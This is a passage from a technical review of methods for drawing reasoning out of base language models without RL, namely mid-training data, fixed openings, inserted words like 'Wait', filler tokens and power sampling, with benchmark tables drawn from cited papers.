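Researchers who get long reasoning from an "unmodified" base model have not changed its released weights, but those weights may already reflect a good deal of reasoning text. *Olmo 3* lists nine sources of synthetic "thinking" data, which together supply 8.3 billion of the 100 billion mid-training tokens. Many of the traces came from models that had been trained to reason, including Alibaba's QwQ and OpenAI's o4-mini. The Allen Institute included the traces to prepare the model for RL and other later training.

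Other developers do the same. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean and English model whose mid-training mix is at least 64% reasoning data, and about half of that data is synthetic.

The high recovery from a fixed opening therefore shows only that Olmo-3-7B did not need RL of its own to reach that accuracy on MATH-500. It does not show that a model can learn to deliberate this way from ordinary human text, because Olmo had already imitated models that learned it through reasoning training. In effect, the base model was already partly distilled from them. The opening also affects how selectively a base model refuses requests, so the choice of training text matters outside mathematics too.

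Counting a typical word shows roughly when the habit appears. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models wrote "wait" while solving MATH-500 problems.

| Model, before any RL or instruction tuning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B after pretraining | 0.04 |
| Olmo-3-7B after mid-training | 4.03 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.18 |
| Xiaomi's MiMo-7B | 4.95 |
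| Qwen3.5, four sizes | 0.93 to 1.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Below 0.01 |

The word became about 100 times as frequent during Olmo's mid-training. This comparison shows the stage at which the increase happened, but not which documents caused it. It does fit the results of the edits, and the reported training mixes of MiMo and SmolLM3 also include reasoning data.

A model with a low count may still have read reasoning text. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 1% of Qwen3-14B's responses contained a phrase such as "wait", "hmm" or "hold on" when the model chose its own opening, compared with 45% when the response began with "Alright". The model had evidently learned the style but rarely started a response in a way that led to it.

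Kou and colleagues also examined 18 RL runs on base models that hardly used the word "wait". It remained rare in 17 of them, although accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points. RL can therefore raise scores without teaching a model to write "wait", but weak baselines inflate the median gain. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 16.9% to 76.0%, but Liu and colleagues had got 69.0% from the same base model by giving it only the question.

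The one exception started from Qwen3-4B-Base. Zhang and colleagues also found that RL made "Wait" much more frequent in this model's output. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the model, because Qwen3's pretraining had a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. It is unclear whether that data included reasoning traces.

### Llama-3.1-8B and the effect of mid-training

No opening that Wang and colleagues tried worked on Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompt that the Allen Institute used for RL, the model scored 0.5% on MATH-500 when it chose its own opening and 2.0% with "Okay". This is not a fair test of its reasoning, because free generation rarely produced an answer that the grader could extract. Four worked examples raised the model's score to 18.7%, but each of the three openings then lowered it, and "Okay" did so by 3.4 points. "Okay" also lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's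 score, by 3 points with the first prompt and 12 with worked examples.

We would expect these results if neither model had learned to associate "Okay" with reasoning, but they do not prove it, because Meta and Alibaba have not released the training data and the researchers tried only a few openings on each model.

Experiments with RL give better evidence that training data limits what later methods can bring out. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same RL to Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Qwen improved a lot, while Llama gained little and typically opened with an answer box, then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

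The researchers then gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training before RL and varied the text:

- High-quality mathematical web pages made RL considerably more effective, while a different collection of such pages helped only a little.
- Making a tenth of the mix short worked solutions added nothing further after RL, unless the mix also contained some instruction data.
- Using long chains of thought for that tenth gave a significant further gain, but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and very long responses.

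With 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size after RL. The improvement came from the data, but only partly from reasoning traces, since good mathematical text helped by itself. The benefit often did not show in the base model's scores before RL, so a standard benchmark can fail to show how much a base model would improve with RL.

Two other papers support the same conclusion. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning tasks to control everything the model had seen. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar tasks. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), the mid-training data consisted of several different self-generated solutions to each question,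 which suggests that the text need not come from a stronger model.

### Models that have read no reasoning traces

Wang and colleagues renamed and redirected the openings of the traces but never removed the traces. Nobody has yet shown how well a fixed opening would work on Olmo-3-7B after full mid-training without the traces. The Allen Institute trained a model without thinking and instruction data, and its average mathematics score was 43.1%, compared with 48.7% when that data was included. But the institute removed both kinds of data at once and did not test openings.

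Three findings suggest that openings would have some effect even without reasoning traces in the training data. "Okay" already helped Olmo at the end of pretraining. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that as pretraining went on, models got better at recovering from mistakes planted in their chains of thought, even without a word such as "Wait" to prompt them. Branching over first tokens also found worked solutions, though only short ones, in PaLM-2 and Mistral-7B. Both models date from 2023, before long reasoning traces were common in training data.

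The missing experiment would repeat the mid-training with the traces replaced by the same amount of ordinary mathematical text, search again for the best opening, and compare the gains. If most of the gain from a fixed opening disappeared, the traces would be its main source, but if most of it remained, the case that ordinary pretraining already teaches this kind of reasoning would be much stronger.

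## Inserting reflection words during generation

Some methods insert a word after the model has started writing, rather than fixing how the response opens. One kind appends a word such as "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop, so that it continues. Another adds a transition word at a chosen point, such as the start of the second paragraph. Both are meant to make the model recheck what it has written and correct its mistakes.

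### Budget forcing

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2025 under the name budget forcing. It controls how long a model reasons in two ways:

- If the model reaches a chosen token limit, the procedure inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to answer.
- If the model tries to end its reasoning too early, the procedure suppresses the marker and appends "Wait". It can do this several times in one response.

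They tested it on s1, a model they made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models. s1 had therefore already gone through instruction tuning and distillation before they appended "Wait" to its output. The extra reasoning raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30.

That gain was not stable. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that the score rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, because s1 kept changing its answer to a single problem. Wu also argues that the token limit accounts for most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning. Cutting responses short lowers accuracy, so accuracy rises with length even if the model gains nothing by continuing past its natural stopping point. Models not trained on long reasoning showed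 the same pattern.

Wu then appended "Wait" to the complete responses of four other models on the same 30 problems. The scores are averages over three runs (two for DeepSeek-V3).

| Model | No "Wait" | One | Two | Answers unchanged after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
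| Qwen-32B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

The largest gain is 3.3 points, which is one problem. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 87% of the time. The models often wrote a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then copied the same solution. Raising the temperature to about 2 made the responses more varied but lowered accuracy for most of the models.

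A more recent test had a similar result. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.5-4B that learned through RL to answer within about 4,000 tokens. After this training, the model no longer gained from longer responses. The researchers removed its final answer, appended "Wait" and let it continue. The model used more tokens, but this did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

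### Base models that stop too early

None of the models above is a base model, but Jin, Yeom and colleagues (2025), in *Well, Keep Thinking*, used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, apparently in their base versions. Their method, adaptive injection decoding, adds one rule to greedy decoding. The first time in a response that the end-of-text marker is among the k most probable next tokens, the method inserts "Well". After that, generation stops when the marker is the most probable token. They set k to 2 for Llama and Gemma and to 5 for Mistral.

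The two baselines use greedy decoding, one from the question alone and the other from the question followed by "Let's think step by step". Each cell gives the accuracy without and with the insertion.

| Model and benchmark | Bare question | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 7.0%, 34.6% | 48.9%, 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiArith | 15.6%, 50.6% | 77.2%, 78.3% |
| Gemma-7B, GSM8K | 49.0%, 45.3% | 38.6%, 44.8% |
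| Gemma-7B, MultiArith | 10.0%, 15.0% | 46.1%, 73.3% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 7.7%, 15.3% | 17.2%, 15.4% |
| Mistral-7B, MultiArith | 16.1%, 27.8% | 29.4%, 37.2% |

The insertion seems to have produced Llama's big gains on the bare question by making the model attempt more problems, without making its attempts much better. Without it, 58% of the model's wrong responses on GSM8K were empty because it produced the end-of-text marker straight away. Another 32% only repeated the question or contained irrelevant text, and about 5% started to reason but broke off. When the model did reason properly without any insertion, it got 32% of the problems right, close to the 35% it scored overall with "Well".

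The method therefore helps less when the model already attempts the problem. With the step-by-step prompt, "Well" lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 14.6 points. One likely reason is that the rule triggers even when the end-of-text marker is only the second most probable token, which can happen in the middle of a sound solution. Results on other tasks were better, and adding "Well" to the prompt raised the average score across the five main benchmarks by 3.5 to 9 points. The gain isn't limited to the smallest models, as Falcon3-10B-Base rose from 43.7% to 57.1% on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

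The choice of word made a large difference. Jin and colleagues tried 29 insertions with Llama-3.1-8B on MultiArith, where the model scored 15.6% without any:

| Inserted text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Well" | 50.6% |
| "So" or "Because" | 49.4% |
| "Step" | 44.4% |
| "The" | 33.3% |
| "I might be wrong." | 33.3% |
| "Wait" | 21.1% |
| "But" | 17.8% |
| "Keep reasoning." | 12.2% |

"Wait" did worse than "The", even though "The" does not suggest checking anything. That makes sense if most of the responses were empty, because the model had nothing to reconsider. "So" and "Because" are natural ways to begin an explanation, whereas "Keep reasoning." often led the model to stop at once or repeat the phrase. The researchers chose "Well" using this benchmark, so its score here is slightly inflated, and its one-point lead over "So" is little evidence that it works better.

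### Reflective wording and correct answers

An inserted word can make a response sound more careful without making it more accurate, so the two effects need separate measurements.

In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first measured how often a base model writes reflections. When Qwen2.5-1.5B worked on MATH-500 problems by itself, it reconsidered its work in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers then took solutions by a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, cut them off just before a "wait", and had the base model continue. It wrote a reflection in 18.6% of cases. This shows that the base model can produce reflections at some of the places where a reasoning model would. But the preceding text came from a reasoning model and stopped where that model had paused, so the figure does not show how often the base model would check its own work. It also does not show whether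 the checks found any mistakes.

The same paper tested how appending "wait" when a model finished a short response affected accuracy. Each cell gives the result without and with the added word, averaged over five runs.

| Model | MATH-500 | Mean tokens on MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.5%, 29.6% | 1,515, 3,993 | 0.2%, 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8%, 46.0% | 1,294, 3,986 | 3.9%, 5.3% |
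| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.0%, 40.1% | 1,613, 3,771 | 3.5%, 2.9% |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 84.1%, 85.5% | 4,755, 10,122 | 29.2%, 30.0% |
| R1-distilled 7B | 92.7%, 93.1% | 3,585, 7,111 | 55.8%, 54.5% |

The two Qwen2.5 base models wrote about three times as much on MATH-500 and gained one or two points, roughly the size of the variation between runs. This closed about 4% of the gap to the distilled model of the same size for the 1.5B model and 3% for the 7B model. These percentages are approximate because DeepSeek built the distilled models from the mathematics versions of Qwen2.5. Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" have lowered a base model's accuracy on AIME. Some researchers add "wait" and amplify selected activations at the same time, so we cannot credit their gains to the word alone.

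*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* is the study that most carefully separates wording from accuracy. The researchers used 40 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-, 13- and 32-billion-parameter models in OLMo-2, the Allen Institute's previous model family. They gave each checkpoint a question and a chain of thought with a planted mistake, added "Wait," and let the model continue. Another language model judged whether the continuation acknowledged the mistake, and the researchers scored the correctness of the answer separately.

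They also compared three endings for the flawed reasoning: no added words, "Wait," and "Wait, I made a mistake". On GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the GSM8K test set, accuracy with "Wait," fitted the formula

accuracy(Wait) = e × accuracy(mistake) + (1 − e) × accuracy(none).

Here e is the share of continuations after "Wait," that acknowledged a mistake, accuracy(mistake) is the accuracy when the added words admitted a mistake, and accuracy(none) is the accuracy without added words, counting only correct answers that did not mention a mistake. For example, if e is 60%, accuracy(mistake) is 50% and accuracy(none) is 20%, the formula predicts an accuracy of 38%. "Wait," worked about as well as words admitting a mistake when the model went on to acknowledge one, and had almost no effect otherwise.

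However, every chain of thought in this test was wrong, so a model that always generated objections to the preceding text would do well. The same behavior would do damage in ordinary use, where some of the text is correct.

Models were also much worse at correcting their own mistakes than planted ones. In a second test, the researchers gave the checkpoints their own wrong answers followed by "Wait,". With more pretraining compute, the checkpoints acknowledged their mistakes more often, but their accuracy rose much less consistently. On GSM8K-Platinum, the acknowledgment rate had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of compute, while accuracy had a correlation of 0.32. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.09.

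The paper reports self-correction in about 64.2% of "task attempts", which overstates how often it happened. The figure is the share of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset in which the model corrected itself at least once. The test was hard, though, because the questions were limited to those that every checkpoint of the same size had answered wrongly.

### Where the word goes

When a word is inserted partway through a response, the text before it also influences what the model writes next. This is why inserting "Okay" in the first two paragraphs raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it in later paragraphs lowered accuracy.

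The model's hidden states show how quickly the earlier text outweighs the inserted word. On 100 problems, Wang and colleagues compared continuations with and without the word and measured the share of the hidden states' nearest neighbours that came from reasoning traces. The table gives the increase in that share, in percentage points.

| Position of "Okay" | At the word | 16 tokens later | 64 tokens later | 256 tokens later |
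|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 2 | 86 | 36 | 29 | 21 |
| Paragraph 3 | 65 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Paragraph 4 | 44 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Paragraph 6 | 37 | 4 | −3 | −3 |

The jump at the word is weak evidence of reasoning, because "Okay" at the start of a paragraph resembles other uses of "Okay" in the same position. The jump also occurs in ordinary web pages, where the share falls from 79% at the word to 5% within eight tokens. The relevant test is whether the next few sentences change. They did in the second paragraph, but by the fourth the model had returned to its earlier approach within 16 tokens.

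This does not explain why late insertions lowered accuracy instead of leaving it unchanged. An unexpected "Okay" may interrupt a solution that was going well. Responses that reach a third paragraph may also differ from those that end sooner, which would make 38% an imperfect baseline for the later positions. "Okay" typically begins a chain of thought, so a word that typically begins a check, such as "Wait," might work better in the middle. In one example, OLMo-2 had to find the input that made a short program print two words in reverse order. It gave the words in the wrong order, but after "Wait," it wrote "I think I got it wrong" and swapped them.

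### Meaning or extra computation

Every added token gives the model another position at which to compute before it answers, so an inserted word might help even if its meaning is irrelevant. Researchers have tested this with filler tokens, which are the same for every question and so carry no information about it.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added between 16 and 8,192 spaces, full stops, dashes and similar characters to the prompts of instruction-tuned models. On multiple-choice questions, this raised accuracy by up to 12.4 points for the smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, and by much less for larger ones. The filler worked best just before "Answer:". Putting it after "Answer:" made accuracy much worse, since the model tended to continue with more filler. Beyond 1,024 added tokens, accuracy nearly always fell to between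 20% and 30%, about what guessing would give.

Extra positions can help, but adding more does not reliably help more, and the type of filler also matters. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 17 types, including lists of animals, digits of pi and Fibonacci numbers, on models that had to answer immediately. The largest gains were about 13 points. For Qwen3-235B-Instruct, every type helped with counting the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with multi-step arithmetic. On four-digit multiplication, random numbers and digits of pi lowered accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples but raised it when there were ten.

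If only the number of added positions mattered, equally long fillers should have similar effects. Another result also counts against the simple computational explanation: on multiplication without worked examples, Qwen3-235B still gained when the researchers prevented the filler from drawing on any earlier text. The filler positions could not have been processing the question, because they had no access to it. Filler can also change the kind of response a model gives. Lists of words lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, as the model dropped the short answer format and wrote long outputs.

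These experiments tested models that answer without a chain of thought, so they apply only indirectly to "Wait" or "Well". A single inserted word adds one position, far fewer than the filler in these tests. Nearly all of the extra computation comes from the text the model writes afterwards. Zhu and colleagues' base models wrote thousands of extra tokens for very little gain, so the content of that text seems to matter much more than its length. The word's ordinary meaning may matter less than the kind of text that usually followed it in training, as the experiments with "Chicken" showed.

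### When an insertion helps

Whether an insertion pays off depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it spoils. Let a be the accuracy before the insertion, r the chance that the model corrects a wrong answer, and d the chance that it abandons a correct one. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d.

A model that is right 80% of the time gains accuracy only if r is more than four times d, while at 20% accuracy r only has to exceed a quarter of d. In Wu's results, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct lost one correct answer after the first "Wait", then regained it and corrected two others after the second. In Zhu and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost more correct answers than it gained.

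For r to be high, the model has to follow the inserted word with a real check, which seems hard to teach even by fine-tuning. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on traces with more reflection mainly made a model's first answer more accurate and did little for its ability to correct that answer. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions to 6,000 problems, varying how many solutions contained a successful correction. Solutions that corrected a mistake were no more useful than solutions that only confirmed a correct answer. An appended "Wait" comes after the first answer, so it relies on the model's ability to correct itself, which this training improved little.

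The response also has to need checking when the word is inserted. Adding "Well" to an empty response can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, which is why it helped so much on Llama's bare questions but did harm once a prompt led the model to write solutions. A rule that inserted the word only when the response had no answer yet would probably keep most of the gain and avoid much of the damage. For a complete response, the rule would need some sign that the answer is wrong. Without a trained model or an answer key, that sign has to come from the base model's own outputs and probabilities.

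## Sampling whole responses by their likelihood

One such sign is the probability that the base model gives to a response as a whole. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used it to get better solutions from base models without adding any words. Their method, power sampling, aims to produce each response x with probability

p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α.

Here p(x) is the base model's probability for response x, the sum runs over all possible responses x′, and α is greater than 1. With α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

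Karan and Du reasoned that if RL mainly makes a base model's likely responses even more likely, sharpening the model's distribution directly should produce a similar gain.

### Why low temperature is different

Sampling at a temperature of 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but it does so one token at a time. The probability of a token is the total probability of all the responses that continue from it. Low-temperature sampling raises that total to the power α, whereas power sampling raises the probability of each response to the power α and then adds up the results.

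Suppose a model writes just two tokens, each of them a or b, with p(aa) = 0, p(ab) = 0.45 and p(ba) = p(bb) = 0.275. (Karan and Du give a similar example, but their probabilities add up to only 0.9.) With α = 2, the first token gets these weights:

| First token | Ordinary probability | Power sampling | Low temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.45 | 0² + 0.45² = 0.2025 | (0 + 0.45)² = 0.2025 |
| b | 0.55 | 0.275² + 0.275² = 0.151 | (0.275 + 0.275)² = 0.3025 |

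The most probable response is `ab`. Power sampling starts with `a` 57% of the time, but low-temperature sampling does so only 40% of the time because it favours `b`, which has more continuations.

In general, power sampling gives token v the weight

p(v)^α × Σ p(y | v)^α,

where the sum runs over the continuations y. This second factor is 1 for a, which has a single continuation, and 0.5 for b. A decoder that picks one token at a time would therefore need to know how concentrated the continuations of each candidate are, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out. The difference can be extreme. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two methods can favour almost entirely different responses even when a response has only two tokens.

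Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, because a likely word can still lead to text with no good continuation. With α = 4, a token with a probability of 11% and one possible continuation outweighs a token with a probability of 80% and 16 equally likely continuations. But the formula doesn't account for correctness. It penalizes 16 wordings of one sound solution as heavily as 16 different mistakes, so experiments are needed to determine whether the method improves accuracy.

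### The Metropolis–Hastings loop

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm that needs only the relative probability of two responses. They build the response in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. The base model writes the next block at a temperature of 1/α.
2. The procedure picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model regenerates everything from there to the end of the current block.
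3. The procedure accepts or rejects the new version, depending on how it compares with the old one.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the procedure moves on to the next block. Later rounds can still go back to earlier blocks.

If x is the current text and x′ is the new version, the chance of accepting x′ is

min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]).

The term q(x′ | x) is the probability that regeneration turns x into x′. Without the q terms, the loop would be biased towards text that regeneration produces often.

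Because the model regenerates text at a temperature of 1/α, much of this formula cancels, leaving the product of Z = Σ p(v)^α over the regenerated positions of x′, divided by the same product for x. The sum runs over the possible next tokens v. With α = 4, Z is about 0.66 where the model splits its probability 90% to 10% between two tokens, and 0.125 where it splits it evenly. A new version is therefore more likely to be accepted if the model concentrates its probability on few tokens at each regenerated position. The answer-confidence score in CoT-decoding is similar, but it covers only the tokens of the final answer.

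With enough rounds, the loop would sample exactly from the target distribution. Karan and Du stopped at ten rounds per block because accuracy on MATH-500 stopped rising after that. They also chose α = 4 based on its results, though accuracy was fairly stable for any α of at least 2.

### Accuracy compared with GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with models trained on the MATH training problems using other researchers' GRPO recipe. They used MATH-500, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, which is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The last two columns give recovery with ordinary sampling (temperature 1) and low-temperature sampling (temperature 0.25) as the respective baselines.

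| Model and benchmark | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO | Recovery, ordinary baseline | Recovery, low-temperature baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% | 117% | 244% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 92% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% | 86% | 70% |
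| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% | 126% | 265% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% | 53% | 29% |

On MATH-500, lowering the temperature achieves 60% to 80% of power sampling's gain over ordinary sampling, with no extra computation. Low temperature is also a more consistent baseline across studies. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Zhou and colleagues measured 35.9% with ordinary sampling, while Karan and Du measured 49.8%, but the two groups' low-temperature scores differ by only half a percentage point.

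The recovery rates above 200% on HumanEval mean little, because GRPO solved only about four to six more of the 164 problems than low-temperature sampling did. The GRPO training also used mathematics, so these scores don't show what RL on programming problems would achieve. The base scores are uncertain too. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) got 64.0% on HumanEval from Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling in *Power-SMC*, which is nearly twice Karan and Du's figure and higher than the GRPO model's score.

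Karan and Du also tested Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and power sampling beat GRPO on all three benchmarks. But GRPO barely improved the model on MATH-500 and lowered its HumanEval score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so this result is weak evidence that power sampling can replace RL.

Zhou and colleagues reran the original sampler and averaged eight runs. It beat low-temperature sampling by about five points on MATH-500 for both Qwen2.5 models and by 2.5 to 4 points on HumanEval, but had no advantage on GPQA. For the newer Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 77.3% on MATH-500 with low-temperature sampling, the gain was only 2.2 points. On AIME, power sampling recovers a much smaller share of RL's gain.

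The responses were not especially long. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 600 tokens with ordinary sampling, 679 with power sampling and 671 after GRPO. These experiments therefore show that power sampling can replace much of what a short RL run adds to ordinary worked solutions, but not that it brings out the long, self-checking reasoning that "Okay" produced in Olmo-3-7B.

Power sampling produced more varied responses than GRPO. Azizi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved about 98% of MATH-500 problems at least once in 16 attempts with power sampling, while the GRPO model levelled off near 90%. However, each power sampling attempt took far more computation than an ordinary response.

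### The computing cost

Each round regenerates half of the existing text on average, so longer responses cost more per token. If T is the length of the response, B the block size and N the number of rounds per block, the procedure generates about N × T² / (4B) tokens. For responses of 679 tokens, Karan and Du put this at 8.84 times the cost of ordinary sampling. The approximation leaves out the first draft and part of the regeneration. A fuller formula from Azizi and colleagues gives the multiple as

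1 + N × (T/B + 1) / 4,

which comes to about 12. For a response of 3,000 tokens, it would be about 43. The method therefore becomes expensive for exactly the kind of long reasoning that developers want from trained models.

The rounds also have to run one after another. In Azizi and colleagues' tests on MATH-500, the original sampler took 16 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling.

### Faster samplers

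Power-SMC replaces the loop with 64 candidate responses generated in parallel. Each candidate has a weight, which the procedure multiplies by Z at every token, so candidates lose weight where the model spreads its probability across several possible next tokens. Every 64 tokens, the procedure checks whether a few candidates hold most of the weight. If so, it copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. At the end, it picks one response at random in proportion to the weights.

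This took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling on MATH-500. It scored 71.5% with Qwen2.5-7B and 76.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly more than the original sampler. But the GPU still has to compute up to 64 responses, and the time saved depends on how much of its capacity would otherwise be idle. In Zhou and colleagues' implementation, which used software designed for fast generation, Power-SMC took about as long as the Metropolis–Hastings samplers.

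Two other groups kept the loop but changed where it regenerates text. A random position usually falls in the middle of a calculation, where the model will write much the same thing again. Zhou and colleagues favor positions where the entropy has just jumped. When they regenerated from the largest jumps, 63% of the resulting answers were distinct, compared with 47% for the smallest. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the chosen positions on MATH-500 without telling it which method had picked them. It labeled 19.6% of the positions picked by their method as real decision points, compared with 5.6% of the random ones.

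Choosing positions this way raised MATH-500 accuracy from 67.4% to 71.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 73.1% to 79.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The increase for Qwen3-8B-Base was 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, use entropy mainly to save time. Their procedure skips any block in which the model is confident throughout. In the other blocks, it regenerates from just before uncertain tokens. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version that rewrites only the current block ran 3.5 to 8.5 times as fast as the original sampler on MATH-500 and up to 12.6 times as fast on HumanEval. Its accuracy was similar, although the main results use the best of four entropy thresholds for each benchmark, which slightly inflates them.

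These results fit the substitution experiments, in which many of the important differences between base and trained models occurred where the base model was undecided. They also raise a problem for the theory, because accuracy does not drop even though Guo and colleagues leave a correction term out of the acceptance rule and their procedure therefore only approximates the target distribution.

### Does the target distribution matter?

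In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) argue that existing samplers never get close to the target distribution and work for a simpler reason. In one Power-SMC run with 64 candidates, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that only about eight candidates still had much weight. By the end, the 64 candidates had only six distinct beginnings among them. Changing α also had little effect on how likely the responses were, though it should have had a large effect.

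They then tried a cruder method that isn't designed to sample from the target distribution. It writes 16 responses in parallel at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four with the highest probability under the base model and copies them. The table also includes a method that writes 16 complete responses and picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token.

| MATH-500 accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
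|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Best of 16 complete responses | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best 4 of 16, every 64 tokens | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |

On mathematics, keeping the most likely partial responses achieved at least 80% of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling on each of the three models. On GPQA, it scored below low-temperature sampling on all three.

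To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match it. Their method, Power-RLOO, uses RL to maximize the average of

α log p(x) − log p_θ(x),

where p is the original model and p_θ is the one in training. This is largest when p_θ equals the power distribution. The training needs no answer key, because the only reward is the original model's own probabilities. It does change the weights, so it serves here as a test of the theory and not as a decoding method.

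If closeness to the target caused the gains, these models should have done best, but the results were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, the highest scores of any method on that model. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached only 43.6% on MATH-500, three points below Power-SMC. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B, collapsed into responses so short that Talwar and colleagues report no score for it.

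The target can favour short responses. Suppose a model writes a full solution 99% of the time, in a million equally likely wordings, and gives a bare answer 1% of the time, always in the same words. Each full solution has a probability of about one in a million. With α = 4, the million solutions together have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸, while the bare answer has a weight of 10⁻⁸. An exact sampler would almost always return the bare answer. Practical samplers avoid this because they start from ordinary low-temperature drafts and do not search long enough to find the short responses.

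These findings suggest that the benefit comes from selecting likely text during generation, since a crude selection rule gives much of the gain and matching the target distribution more closely can remove it. The evidence is less clear for the original Metropolis–Hastings sampler. Talwar and colleagues say it moves towards increasingly probable text because the ratio of p(x′)^α to p(x)^α dominates the acceptance rule, but that ratio cancels at the regeneration temperature Karan and Du used.

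Selecting among finished responses does not fully explain the sampler's accuracy either. Zhou and colleagues gave this method as many tokens as their sampler used, and picked the response with the highest average log-probability. When the responses were sampled at low temperature, this method scored 74.4% on MATH-500 for both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 78.8% and 80.1% for their sampler. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it did worse than a single low-temperature response, which scored 77.6%. They did not test selection during generation, which was the stronger rule for Qwen2.5-7B in Talwar and colleagues' comparison.

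Likely responses can also share the same mistake. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) shows that power sampling can raise the total probability of correct responses and still lower the accuracy of a majority vote. For example, the correct answer might rise from 40% to 45% of responses while the most common wrong answer rises from 30% to 50%. A single response is then more likely to be right, but a majority vote over many responses will usually pick the wrong answer.

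Good responses are even harder to find this way when the base model rarely produces their opening words. Qwen3-14B-Base began with "Alright" only about 4% of the time, although doing so greatly improved its accuracy. At a temperature of 0.25, an opening with a probability of 4% becomes more than 4,000 times rarer than one with a probability of a third, so regenerating from the start of the response would hardly ever produce it.

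## Steering the base model with directions from a reasoning model

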